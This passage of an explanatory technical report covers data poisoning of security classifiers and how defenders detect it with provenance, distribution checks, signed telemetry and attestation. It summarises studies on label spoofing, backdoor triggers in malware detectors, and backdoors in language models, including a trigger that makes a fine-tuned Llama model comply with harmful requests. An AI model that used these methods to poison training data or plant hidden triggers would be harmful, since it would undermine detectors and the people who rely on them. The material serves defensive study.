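# Provenance and Distribution Checks on the Training Data of Security AI

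## How security models learn from data that attackers can reach

Security models are statistical programs that sort digital activity into harmful and harmless. A malware classifier scores files, a spam filter scores messages, and an intrusion detector scores network connections or logins. A training algorithm derives their rules from past examples, most of which carry a label such as "malicious" or "benign". The examples come from telemetry, which consists of the records and files that sensors, endpoint agents (monitoring programs on customers' computers), mail systems and networks send to a security vendor or team.

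Malware collections consist of files that attackers made, so a vendor who refused all material from attackers would have no malware to train on. An attacker who guesses that a file will end up in a training set can therefore build it for that purpose. Data poisoning means deliberately adding, altering, relabelling or removing training data to change what a model learns. Defenders have two broad kinds of check against it. Provenance checks establish where an item came from and whether anyone changed it on the way, while distribution checks compare new data with old and flag changes in its volume or make-up. Both apply to the training pipeline, the repeating sequence of steps from data collection to the release of a new version of the model.

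### One turn of the cycle

Large security companies get files from their customers' machines, sharing agreements and commercial feeds, as Joyce, Zak and colleagues explain in *EMBER2024* (2025). Many of these files pass through public platforms such as VirusTotal, which scans any file a visitor uploads with about 70 antivirus products. Attackers can upload files to these platforms too. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual process, in which a company acquires large volumes of labelled files from such platforms, adds a small set vetted by its own staff, and trains on both. There are too many files to inspect by hand. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) cites Microsoft's report of 4.5 million new malware files blocked every day in 2025.

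The files then need labels. EMBER2024 is a public research data set of 3.2 million files, and its makers documented their labelling in full. They fetched VirusTotal's results for each file within a day of its first upload and again at least 90 days later. They labelled a file benign if no product flagged it on a re-scan at least 30 days after the first upload, and malicious if five or more products without known ties to one another flagged it. They discarded everything in between. The threshold of five is a choice. For the earlier EMBER data, *EMBERSim* (2023) reports more than 40 detections behind each malicious label, so a file with a dozen detections would count as malware in EMBER2024 but not in the earlier data.

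Labels also come from analysts who investigate alerts and from mail users who press the junk button. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) points out that analysts and sandboxes (isolated machines that run a suspicious file and log its behaviour) both fall behind the daily volume, so reliable labels arrive late. One stopgap is to use the model's own confident predictions as labels. The next version then learns from any early mistakes and repeats them with more confidence. Researchers call this self-poisoning, and it can happen without an attacker.

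Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, put the whole intake step into one formula. In slightly simpler notation, let D be the existing training set, I the incoming feed, A the samples that an adversary slips into it, and Γ the labelling rule, which returns 0 for benign, 1 for malicious and ⊥ for "no label, reject". The new training set is

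D′ = D ∪ { (x, Γ(x)) : x ∈ I ∪ A, Γ(x) ≠ ⊥ }

The pipeline receives I and A as a single stream, and Γ is the only gate.

Feature extraction turns each file into numbers. EMBER2024 uses 2,568 of them for a Windows program, including the frequency of each byte value, sizes from the file's headers, matches against 76 strings or string patterns, and details of any digital signature. Joyce and colleagues used these numbers to train a LightGBM classifier, a large set of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The training set had 2,626,000 files from 52 consecutive weeks, and the test set had 606,000 files from the next 12. The classifier caught 94.48% of the malware at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the benign files.

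Testing on later weeks matters because a random split would let the model train on files from the same weeks as the test. But the test labels come from the same antivirus votes as the training labels, so the test misses errors common to both. A trusted set, which is a small collection of verified data that the attacker can't reach, is kept for this reason. If the results satisfy the vendor, it releases the model to customers' machines, where the model's verdicts help determine which files come back as telemetry for the next round.

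### Why the retraining cannot stop

A vendor could end the exposure by no longer updating a model it trusts, but the model would become less accurate within a year. Saul and colleagues trained a classifier on files that had appeared by September 2019 and tested it month by month on later ones. Its F1 score, which combines recall (the share of malware caught) and precision (the share of alarms that were right), fell from 0.975 to 0.91. With monthly updates, average recall over the period was 0.958 instead of 0.936, and false alarms were slightly rarer.

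Joyce and colleagues saw far less decay over their 12 test weeks, except on malware from 75 families (groups of related programs) that were absent from the training data. The area under the precision-recall curve, for which 1 is perfect, was 0.90 for those families and 0.997 for the whole test set. Some of that gap arises because malware made up under 1% of the files in the new-family test and half of those in the full one, and rarity alone lowers the measure. A freeze of a few weeks probably does little to weaken detection of known families, but a year-long freeze weakens detection considerably.

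Legitimate software also changes. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) tested detectors trained on apps from 2012 to 2015 against apps from 2016 to 2019. Most of them missed more malware and raised more false alarms on harmless apps. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a single-author preprint, Canale (2026) simulated an abrupt version of this problem by withholding all harmless programs built with Microsoft's MSVC compiler from training. MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, then gave 18% of those programs a malware score above 0.999. A tree model that used structural features was barely affected, so the effect depends heavily on the features a model uses.

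When to retrain is still an open question. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares never retraining, retraining at fixed intervals, and retraining only when a drift detector (a method that scores how far new data departs from the training data) reports a change. Retraining only when the detector reports a change saves work, but it also gives anyone who can trigger the detector some influence over when the model is retrained.

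The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes how retraining a detector can give attackers a way to corrupt it. Operators of industrial plants often retrain their attack detectors on new sensor readings because the plant's normal signals drift. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the detector to accept them, so that it later treats the real attack as normal.

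### Poisoning by aim and by means

Some poisoning makes a model so unreliable on all inputs that its owner cannot use it, which NIST calls an availability attack. An early example, from 2008, targeted spam filters. The researchers generated spam that contained long runs of words common in legitimate mail, and a filter that learned from it began to block real messages. Because the poisoned messages were all actually spam, this was clean-label poisoning, in which each inserted sample carries its correct label. NIST considers this kind of poisoning realistic for malware too, since attackers submit the files while somebody else labels them.

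A targeted attack causes errors on only a few chosen inputs, perhaps one tool that the attacker plans to use, and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when an input contains a pattern the attacker chose, so the attacker must influence the training data and later put the same pattern into the files he wants to get past the model. General degradation usually shows in the ordinary accuracy figures, but targeted errors and backdoors may not, so a defender who watches only those figures can miss them.

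*A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) models an attacker who may insert, delete or modify at most ρ training samples, in any combination. Relabelling is a modification that changes only a sample's label. However, *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) observes that an outsider who has not breached the defender's database can normally only insert new samples.

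An outsider can change labels or remove records in security training data without access to the database. Where labels come from antivirus verdicts, causing antivirus products to misjudge a file changes its label (label spoofing). Silencing a sensor removes records before they reach any database. *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks* (Barash, Farchi and colleagues, 2021) showed that omitting training data can be enough to force an error on a chosen input. Success rates were above 80% when the attacker knew the model, though the tests used image and text data rather than security data.

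Evasion, unlike poisoning, alters an input to a finished model and leaves the model unchanged. Saul and colleagues cite evidence that malware developers practise evasion by uploading early versions to public scanners and revising them until no product flags them. If a malicious file evades a continuously retrained model and the labelling step also marks it as harmless, the file enters the next training set and the evasion becomes poisoning. Dolejš and colleagues built their attack on this route, using malware modified to pass as benign at intake.

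### Three ways for a distribution to shift

If x is the features of an item and y is its label, the data has a joint distribution P(x, y) = P(y|x)P(x), and distribution shift is any change in that distribution over time. Alam and colleagues divide such changes into covariate shift, a change in P(x); label shift, a change in P(y); and concept shift, a change in P(y|x), the probability of a label given the features. Each kind of shift can have an innocent or a hostile cause.

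P(x) changes when a large software maker switches compilers, or when an attacker uploads thousands of files that share one odd feature. P(y) changes when a vendor adds a feed consisting mostly of malware, or when an attacker floods the intake with harmless files, diluting the malware. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, illustrates a change in P(y|x) with a merger, after which employees begin to open files across two organisations and a pattern of access that once suggested theft now means ordinary work. An attacker can imitate such a change through label spoofing, which causes the same features to arrive with the opposite label. Spoofing doesn't change the true relation between features and labels, but a defender estimates P(y|x) from recorded labels, where a corrupted label and a real change of meaning can look the same.

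The three quantities also do not change independently. Suppose that 60% of malicious files and 10% of benign ones are packed, meaning compressed in a way that hides their contents. If malware makes up 20% of the intake, a packed file is malicious with probability 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08) = 0.60. If the share of malware rises to 50%, while the malware itself stays the same and every label is correct, that probability rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05) ≈ 0.86, and the proportion of packed files in the intake rises from 20% to 35%.

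Security researchers commonly call all of these changes "concept drift", but some papers use other terms or disagree about what changes. *FARM* (2026) uses "label drift" for the arrival of new malware families and "covariate drift" for changes within a family. *Optimized Deep Learning Models for Malware Detection under Concept Drift* (2023) holds that drift in malware affects only the inputs, whereas Alam and colleagues hold that evolving malware changes P(y|x), the probability of label y given input x. Which view is right depends largely on what x is. The correct label for a complete file rarely changes, but the correct label for a list of 2,568 numbers describing the file can, because new malware may take on values that only harmless software used to have. It is clearer to use "distribution shift" for any change and "concept drift" only for a change in the relation between inputs and correct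 labels.

### An invented vendor

The following vendor is invented, and its round numbers serve only for calculation. It receives 100,000 files a day from five kinds of source.

| Source | Share | Files a day | Who can place a file there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' endpoint agents | 40% | 40,000 | Anyone who controls a customer's machine or becomes a customer |
| Public malware-sharing service | 30% | 30,000 | Anyone |
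| Partner companies | 15% | 15,000 | Anyone whose files reach a partner's own feeds |
| Software makers | 10% | 10,000 | An insider, or an intruder at the software maker |
| Honeypots (decoy machines) | 5% | 5,000 | Anyone who attacks a decoy |

Suppose an attacker uploads 300 files a day to the sharing service. That is 1% of the service's flow and 0.3% of the vendor's daily intake of 100,000 files, or 9,000 files out of 3 million in a 30-day month. The poison fraction, the share of the training data that the attacker controls, can be higher. If the labelling rule rejects a quarter of each day's files as uncertain but accepts all of the attacker's, the attacker controls 300 of the remaining 75,000 files, or 0.4%.

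### Authentic, unaltered and false

Provenance is evidence of where an item came from and who or what produced it. Lineage is the record of every step the item went through between collection and training. Integrity means nobody has changed the item without authorisation since a stated point. The definition of data integrity that NSA quotes from the US intelligence community includes provenance and lineage, but the three are worth separating because each needs its own evidence.

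Suppose an attacker installs the invented vendor's endpoint agent on his own machine and marks his own malware as safe. The agent sends in the file with that verdict. A valid digital signature ties the report to the agent, a matching cryptographic hash (a short code computed from the data) shows that nobody has altered the report since the agent signed it, and the pipeline's log accounts for every later step. Provenance, integrity and lineage are all in order, but the label is wrong. NSA's guidance likewise says that content credentials, which are cryptographically secured metadata on a file's origin and editing, do not on their own establish that the content is true.

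Training labels can be false even when nobody has tampered with them. EMBER2024 includes a separate set of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal detected at first. When the files were scanned again at least 30 days later, five or more unrelated products flagged each one. A vendor that trained on the first results would have taught its model that all 6,315 files were benign. Only re-scanning exposed the error, because the first results were an accurate record of what the scanners had found, and cryptographic signatures and hashes can't show that such a record is mistaken about the files.

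## How poisoned data enters, and how little of it is needed

The route by which an attacker gets false data into a training set largely determines which signs a defender can look for. These signs may appear in the volume of incoming data, the mix of sources, the labels or the features, but few attacks affect all four.

### The routes and their traces

Public file-sharing services are the easiest way for poisoned data to enter. An attacker who needs many samples will usually derive them from a few originals, which produces a jump in the volume of one malware family and clusters of files with nearly identical features. Both signs appeared in a well-known case, in which researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in samples of one ransomware family, many of which had reached a popular sharing platform within a short time. All the samples had the same compile time, according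 to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, and the researchers concluded that someone had used a code-rewriting tool to turn one original into many variants. Some variants couldn't run, but vendors still classified them as the ransomware. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the case as a poisoning of VirusTotal. McAfee's first-hand account is good evidence for the uploads and the resulting labels, but it doesn't show that any trained model got worse or why the uploader did it.

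D'Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues (2023) point out in *Lookin' Out My Backdoor! Investigating Backdooring Attacks Against DL-driven Malware Detectors* that an attacker can also feed files to a vendor by running its endpoint agent on his own machine. They expect him to favour harmless files that the current model flags by mistake, because vendors work hard to remove false alarms and are likely to include such files in the next update. This barely changes the total volume of files, but it may change the mix of sources if a few recently enrolled machines account for many of the files that nobody else has seen, or for many of the corrected false alarms. A compromised customer machine is harder to spot because it has an ordinary history, and one that the attacker stops from reporting shows up only as a drop in volume.

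User reports put labels on messages that the mail provider already holds. Poisoning through these reports changes the labels but not the mail, so the trace may be a burst of "not spam" reports on one campaign or from one group of accounts. Elie Bursztein, then head of Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts to poison Gmail's filter between late 2017 and early 2018 by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate mail. Google could see both the reports and the filter, so there is little reason to doubt that the attempts took place, but his account leaves open whether they ever made the filter less accurate.

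Outside labels and partner feeds bring other companies' errors into the pipeline. A false antivirus verdict may show up as a conflict between label and features, when a file labeled as malware closely resembles harmless software. If several products copy a verdict from one another, the conflict is easy to miss because their votes look like independent confirmation. The contents of a partner's feed can also change while its volume and share of the source mix stay the same. D'Onghia and colleagues add that some vendors build their products on detection engines bought from competitors, who could hide backdoors in them.

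In August 2015 Reuters reported that two unnamed former employees of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab had accused it of sabotaging rivals' products so that they flagged harmless files as malicious, partly by anonymously submitting doctored files to VirusTotal. Kaspersky denied this. Executives at Microsoft, AVG and Avast had told Reuters that unknown parties had tried to induce false alarms in their products, so the attempts are better supported than the allegation that Kaspersky was behind them.

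Insiders with write access can bypass the intake. D'Onghia and colleagues single out the staff who label data or manage updates, since a colluding employee can assign the wrong label. Monitoring the volume and sources of incoming data will not detect this. The remaining evidence is a mismatch between the training set and the records of what arrived, such as a sample with no recorded arrival or a label that changed without new evidence. If a data set is distributed as a list of web addresses, an outsider can sometimes tamper with it in a similar way by replacing the content at an address after it is listed.

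### Harmless apps with malware labels

Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) introduced the term label spoofing in *Trust Under Siege* and built AndroVenom to test the idea on Android apps. Their attacker adds an inert piece of known malware to a harmless app. Antivirus products recognise the piece, a vendor who relies on their verdicts labels the app as malware, and the vendor's model learns to associate ordinary features with malware. The target is the vendor's model, not the antivirus products. The 2026 journal version keeps the preprint's headline figures and adds a third method of feature extraction.

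The labelling step worked on VirusTotal, a real platform. The researchers uploaded 160 altered apps, and every one was flagged, by 13 of 62 products on average. They also uploaded 20,284 apps unpacked and rebuilt without the malicious piece, and no product flagged any of them. With a labelling threshold of five products, as in EMBER2024, the altered apps would probably have entered a training set as malware.

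Lan and colleagues simulated the training step to avoid polluting public data any further. They used 80% of a set of about 41,000 apps, half of them malicious, for training. They relabelled between 1% and 20% of the training set from harmless to malicious and averaged the results over ten random splits. Drebin features cover permissions, function calls and network addresses, MaMaDroid features describe sequences of calls, and MalScan features come from the graph of which functions call which. The table gives the percentage of malware caught at two alarm thresholds, a strict one that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless apps and a looser one that wrongly flags 1%.

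| Features and model | Strict: clean | Strict: 1% poison | Strict: 20% poison | Looser: clean | Looser: 1% poison | Looser: 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear model | 60.1 | 56.9 | 23.4 | 92.4 | 91.4 | 57.3 |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 85.2 | 83.9 | 71.8 | 96.5 | 96.0 | 91.3 |
| Drebin, neural network | 54.9 | 43.3 | 7.9 | 90.3 | 88.3 | 46.7 |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 60.0 | 56.4 | 40.8 | 85.8 | 85.0 | 80.5 |
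| MalScan, random forest | 67.8 | 66.0 | 56.2 | 88.4 | 88.5 | 81.6 |

These figures are milder than the abstract's claim that models suffer denial of service with as little as 1% poison. At the looser threshold, models lost at most 2 points, and one lost nothing. At the strict threshold, they lost 1 to 12 points, but results for the same model also varied from split to split, with standard deviations of 3 to 14 points. Broad failure took much more poison, and it hit the linear model and the neural network far harder than the tree-based models.

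A second experiment tried to get a single harmless app, TikTok, flagged as malware. The researchers added slightly varied copies of its features to the training data, all labelled as malware. At the looser threshold, five copies, or 0.015% of the training set, were enough to make four of the five models flag the real TikTok in every split and the neural network flag it in 80% of splits. Detection of other malware hardly changed. At the strict threshold, five copies worked in 80 to 90% of splits against the two random forests but never against the boosted trees, and even 1,000 copies failed against the linear model. The experiment had only one target, and the copies existed only as feature values that never passed through an antivirus product, so the study did not test the full 0.015% attack from upload to trained model.

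According to the abstract, the targeted attack also evades anomaly detectors. Lan and colleagues tested one, Deep k-NN, against 100 copies of TikTok rather than five. It compares each training sample's label with the labels of its k nearest neighbours in feature space. At the looser threshold, the attack still succeeded in 90 to 100% of splits. The copies lie close together and all have the same false label, so each copy's label matches its neighbours' labels. With only five copies, a check of 11 neighbours would include at least seven other apps, so the filter might do better, but the experiment didn't test this. The strict threshold stopped some attacks, but with MalScan features the share of malware caught fell from about 63% to 15%, a loss no vendor would accept.

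Spoofed apps leave little trace in these kinds of features, because the extractors ignore the part of the app that holds the malicious piece. But they do leave a trace in provenance, because rebuilding an app invalidates its developer's digital signature. A spoofed collection therefore contains "malicious" copies of legitimate apps under unfamiliar signatures. Lan and colleagues suggest that antivirus companies could use lists of original signatures to protect some legitimate apps.

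Poison fractions this small are hard to detect from file counts. The invented vendor keeps 75,000 files a day after labelling, or 2.25 million in a 30-day month. A poison fraction of 0.015% would be about 340 files a month, or 11 a day, among the 30,000 that arrive daily from the sharing service. If files arrived independently, chance alone would make the daily total vary by about √30,000 ≈ 173. A poison fraction of 1% would need 750 files a day and might stand out, although real uploads come in bursts and vary more than this calculation assumes.

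### Altered malware with harmless labels

AndroVenom makes harmless software look malicious to the labeller. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) examines the opposite error, malware labelled as harmless. Košťál and Jureček used existing tools to alter tens of thousands of real malicious Windows programs so that a classifier would score them as harmless, then added some of the altered files to the training data of a new classifier. Their experiments represent a pipeline in which another model labels the added files and mislabels a share τ of them as harmless. At τ = 0 all the added files are labelled correctly, and at τ = 1 all are labelled harmless.

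With no files added to its training data, the new classifier missed 26.1% of the altered malware in a held-out test. When altered files, all mislabeled, made up 0.5% of the training data, it missed 92.8%. Its F1 score on ordinary test files was 0.996 in both cases and fell only to 0.991 with 20% poison. The damage didn't show up in the ordinary test set because those files were unaltered, so a vendor would need altered malware in its trusted set to detect it.

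The effect depended on how many of the added files were mislabelled. When at most 10% were, the classifier generally became better at catching altered malware, but from 20% upwards it became clearly worse. A vendor who refused all altered malware would therefore lose useful training material.

However, the headline figure comes from an easy setting for the attacker. The data covered only 17 malware families, with many similar files in each, and Košťál and Jureček attribute the classifier's suspiciously good scores to this low diversity. On their other collection, sorted by type of malware, the same classifier found only 27.5% of the malicious files. The test files also came from the same altering tools as the poison, so the alterations in training and testing were very similar. A classifier trained on the other, more varied collection missed 72.9% of altered malware before any poisoning.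 Wrong labels raised that rate too, but it took a somewhat larger share of them to do so.

### Triggers that the models barely learned

D'Onghia and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano, however, found one kind of poisoning surprisingly hard. They trained MalConv and AvastNet, another neural network that reads raw bytes, on 500,000 Windows files each. They then simulated an update with about 64,000 newer files, some of which carried the backdoor's pattern, or trigger. The attack succeeded if the updated model missed malware containing the trigger.

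The simplest attack puts a fixed string of bytes into harmless files, which keep their correct label. The attacker hopes the model will learn to treat the string as a sign that a file is harmless, but MalConv hardly learned this association.

| Trigger and labels | Attacker's knowledge of the model | Model | Poison fraction | Triggered malware missed, best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string, correct labels | Design | MalConv | 30% | 8.5% |
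| Fixed string, correct labels | Design | AvastNet | 5% | 39.4% |
| Fixed string, false labels | Full, with access to training data | Both | 30% | 79–91% |
| Pattern in the model's internal features, correct labels | Design and weights | MalConv | 0.1% | 100% |
| Same, correct labels | Design, plus 20% of the original training data | MalConv | 3% | 38% |
| Same, correct labels | Design only | MalConv | 9% | 32% |

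AvastNet's rate peaked at 39.4%, and larger poison fractions with the same string gave lower rates. Retraining on a small clean data set removed the fixed-string backdoors.

Labels explain much of the difference between the rows. A competent model doesn't need the string to classify a harmless file with a correct label, because the rest of the file is enough. If the file is malware with a false label, the string may be the only thing that accounts for the label, so the model learns it. Košťál and Jureček assumed false labels, as did Lan and colleagues. Correct labels don't guarantee safety, though. An attacker with a complete copy of the model could choose a pattern to which it was already sensitive, and then needed only 32 files. Severi and colleagues' explanation-guided backdoors also depend on choosing the pattern carefully. When the attacker didn't have the model's weights, the success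 rate in Milan dropped below 40%, even with far more poisoned data.

It is hard to say how much more. D'Onghia and colleagues describe the 3% and 9% attacks as 15,000 and 45,000 files, which are shares of the original 500,000 files and not of the 64,000 in the update, but they describe the 0.1% attack as 32 files among 32,000. Anyone comparing poison fractions, across studies or within one, has to check which total each fraction is based on.

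The attacks also had different aims. The Milan backdoor was meant to work for any malware carrying the trigger, and the researchers tested it on 4,000 files. AndroVenom's five copies only had to change the verdict on one app. That difference probably matters as much as the choice of model in the dispute over how little poison is enough.

### Why a count can matter more than a fraction

A simplified calculation shows why the aim matters. Let R be the region of feature space where the attacker wants to change the model's answer, n_R the number of clean training samples in that region, and m the number of poisoned samples he places there. A model that follows the majority in each region gives R the attacker's label when

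m > n_R

To damage a model in general, an attacker must poison a region that covers much of the ordinary data. If that region holds a share q of the N clean samples, it contains n_R = qN of them, and the number of poisoned samples needed grows in proportion to the data set. A backdoor trigger that never occurs in clean data has n_R = 0, however large N becomes, and a single unusual app has an n_R close to 0. Real models also draw on neighbouring regions, and many are set not to learn from very few samples. Košťál and Jureček, for instance, tried tree settings that required at least 50, 100 or 200 training samples at the end of each branch. But such a minimum is also a fixed number of samples, so it does not grow with N.

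AndroVenom's general attack behaved roughly as the calculation predicts. In a small data set, relabelling 8 of 800 apps lowered the linear model's detection rate by 5.9 points at the strict threshold. In the large set, relabelling 328 apps, also 1%, lowered it by 3.2 points. The results vary too much between splits for the exact figures to be reliable, but relabelling eight apps in the large set would presumably have had almost no effect. Lan and colleagues didn't test whether five copies of TikTok would still be enough among millions of apps.

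The largest test of whether the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data used language models, which some security tools now use to summarise alerts or sort suspicious mail. Researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published it in October 2025 as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a certain trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

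The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which the 250 documents made up 0.00016%. For the smallest model trained on the standard amount of text, their share was 0.0035%, more than twenty times as high, yet the attack was about as successful. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is, after the trigger. A rise of 50 meant visibly damaged text, and by the end of training the rise exceeded 200 in all the models with 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

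Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. Across poison fractions from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. Putting many of them in the same training step made the attack less efficient, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate steps to learn the behaviour.

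Another experiment is closer to how a security company might build such a tool, which is to take a finished model and train it further on the company's own examples. In this experiment, poisoned examples trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of ordinary data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. That fits the calculation above, because the extra data consisted of harmless requests, which did not contradict the trigger. The researchers always included an equal number of examples in which the model refused harmful requests without the trigger, so that it learned to distinguish requests with the trigger from those without it.

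None of this shows that 250 documents could make a language model ignore a particular piece of malware. Gibberish is easy to teach and measure. Anthropic says in its account of the study that it's unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, and the researchers didn't test whether the backdoors from pretraining would survive the safety training models normally get before release.

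Anthropic also argues that getting a chosen document into the training data is a bigger obstacle for an attacker than the number of documents needed. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make that page longer. This is somewhat reassuring for a company that trains on public web text, but less so for the invented vendor, which takes in a lot of data from a public sharing service.

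## Authenticating telemetry at its source

The invented vendor can't establish who uploads files to a public sharing service, but it controls the software that reports from its customers' machines and from any honeypots it runs. These two sources supply 45,000 of its 100,000 files a day, and the vendor can require proof that each of their records came from a particular device and wasn't changed in transit. For the other 55,000, it can usually authenticate only the partner or service that passed the file on.

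### Enrolment and signed messages

The proof depends on a pair of keys. The device uses a private key to compute a digital signature over a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one. The vendor records which public key belongs to which device in a step called enrolment.

Cloudflare's *Hardware-backed registration* describes this step for a security client that runs on company computers. The client generates the key pair inside a security chip that never releases the private key. On Windows and Linux, this chip is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The client then requests a certificate, a signed statement that ties the public key to the registration. Cloudflare issues one valid for 90 days and rejects any later request that arrives without it. The client must prove on each connection that it can use the private key, so a stolen copy of the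 certificate is useless on another machine.

After enrolment, a device d can send a record m in the form

(d, n, t, m, σ), where σ = Sign(s_d, d ‖ n ‖ t ‖ m)

Here n is a sequence number that rises by one with each record, t is the time on the device's clock, s_d is the private key, and ‖ joins the parts. The receiver uses the public key registered for d to check σ. The check fails if anyone has altered any part of the message or signed it with another device's key. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a draft standard for status reports from AI agents, likewise requires the server to reject a report whose claimed identity doesn't match its credential, unless the sender has explicit permission to report on others.

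The receiver compares each record's sequence number with the last one it accepted from that device. Suppose the last number was 841, and records numbered 842, 842 and 845 arrive. If the two records numbered 842 are identical, the second is either a replay by an attacker or a harmless retransmission, and the receiver can drop it in both cases. If they differ, two machines may be using one identity, or someone may have restored the machine from an old backup. Records 843 and 844 may be late, but if they never arrive, the device lost them or somebody withheld them. Sequence numbers don't expose every omission. If an attacker stops the agent from detecting an event, the event gets no number and leaves no gap. A device that goes silent leaves no gap either, so the vendor also needs regular messages confirming that the agent is running.

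Timestamps matter because a backdated record could end up in the baseline window, the past period against which the vendor compares new data. The receiver can compare the timestamp t with its own clock, but a mismatch doesn't prove backdating, because a laptop that has been offline for a week will legitimately send old records, and some clocks are wrong. The server can also send an unpredictable number, called a nonce, which the device signs along with its reply. The signature must then be newer than the nonce. If the device's clock runs steadily but shows the wrong time, the server can use the exchange to measure the error and correct later timestamps. However, the device may have collected the values long before it signed them.

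Cloudflare's client signs the opening of each connection, not each record. This protects data in transit, but anyone who trains a model on a record months later has to trust the server that received it. A signature stored with the record lets them check the record themselves. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) applies the same idea to whole data sets through signed manifests. NSA recommends quantum-resistant signatures for training data, which makes sense for records that a vendor may keep for years.

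### How well deployed agents do this

Public evidence on deployed agents is limited and comes mostly from manuals and vulnerability reports. In 2026, Cloudflare left hardware-backed registration off by default and didn't offer it on phones. Under the default setting, the client proves its identity with a token in the device's key store, and an attacker who extracts the token can use it from another machine.

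According to CrowdStrike's *CVE 2025-1146*, its Linux sensor could incorrectly check the certificate of the cloud server it connected to. An attacker who controlled the network traffic could exploit this flaw, but CrowdStrike found and fixed it and had not seen anyone exploit it. Signatures on individual records would still have exposed any alteration in transit, which is another reason to sign the records as well as secure the connection.

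Researchers at Infoguard Labs claim that the link between Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint and its cloud service had unpatched authentication flaws, according to Harris (2025) in *Alleged Microsoft Defender Flaws Remain Unpatched, Enabling Authentication Bypass And Malware Uploads*. SC Media's *Researchers uncover major flaws in Microsoft Defender* reports that these flaws could let attackers submit false telemetry. Both accounts are second-hand, and three products are too few to judge a market by. Still, a vendor shouldn't assume that its servers enforce the checks in its design documents. It can test them by sending records with missing or mismatched credentials to its own service and confirming that the service rejects them.

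### What remote attestation adds

A valid signature shows that someone used the device's key, but not which program used it. If malware takes over the machine, the chip will sign the malware's data too. In remote attestation, a device supplies evidence of the software it is running. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues set out a common model of this in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. In their terms, the customer's computer is the Attester, the service that judges its evidence is the Verifier, and the vendor's intake server, which acts on the judgement, is the Relying Party.

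The device collects this evidence as it starts. Code that is hard to change, such as start-up code in read-only memory, measures the bootloader before running it, typically by computing its hash. The bootloader then measures the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel can measure the security agent. Each layer stores or signs its measurement so that the next layer can't alter it, which prevents a modified kernel from falsifying its own measurement. The device signs the measurements with a protected key and can include a nonce to show that they aren't from an earlier session.

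The Verifier compares the measurements with reference values for the expected software. It also needs an endorsement, usually from the manufacturer, that the signing key belongs to genuine hardware. The device can send the Verifier's signed result to the intake server, or the intake server can forward the raw evidence to the Verifier and wait for the result.

Attestation lets the vendor verify that a machine holding a certain key started with an unmodified kernel and the released version of the agent. An attacker then can't simply replace the agent with a program that invents records, provided that no other program can use the key that signs telemetry. Otherwise the attacker could run the genuine agent to pass the check and use another program to sign false records.

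The result can go out of date. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device's state can change immediately after it produces its evidence, so a measurement taken at start-up won't reveal an attacker who breaks into the running agent an hour later. Its reliability also depends on how the manufacturer installs the keys, because an attacker who compromises that process can forge evidence or get their own key endorsed.

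Attestation is also hard to apply to every device. The Verifier needs reference values for every legitimate version of the software it checks, and the common format for publishing them was still a draft in 2026, according to the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*. Microsoft's *Windows enrollment attestation* describes a narrower check, which uses the TPM when a device enrols in the company's management service. Virtual machines can't pass it, even with a virtual TPM, and physical machines can fail because of outdated firmware or a missing certificate, so a failure is weak evidence of an attack. A vendor that refused every device that failed this check would lose the telemetry from cloud servers and virtual desktops.

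### Logs that reveal tampering

A device that is offline has to keep its records locally, where an attacker who takes it over can try to rewrite them. A hash chain links each record to all earlier ones. If H is a cryptographic hash function and m_i is record number i, then

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ m_i)

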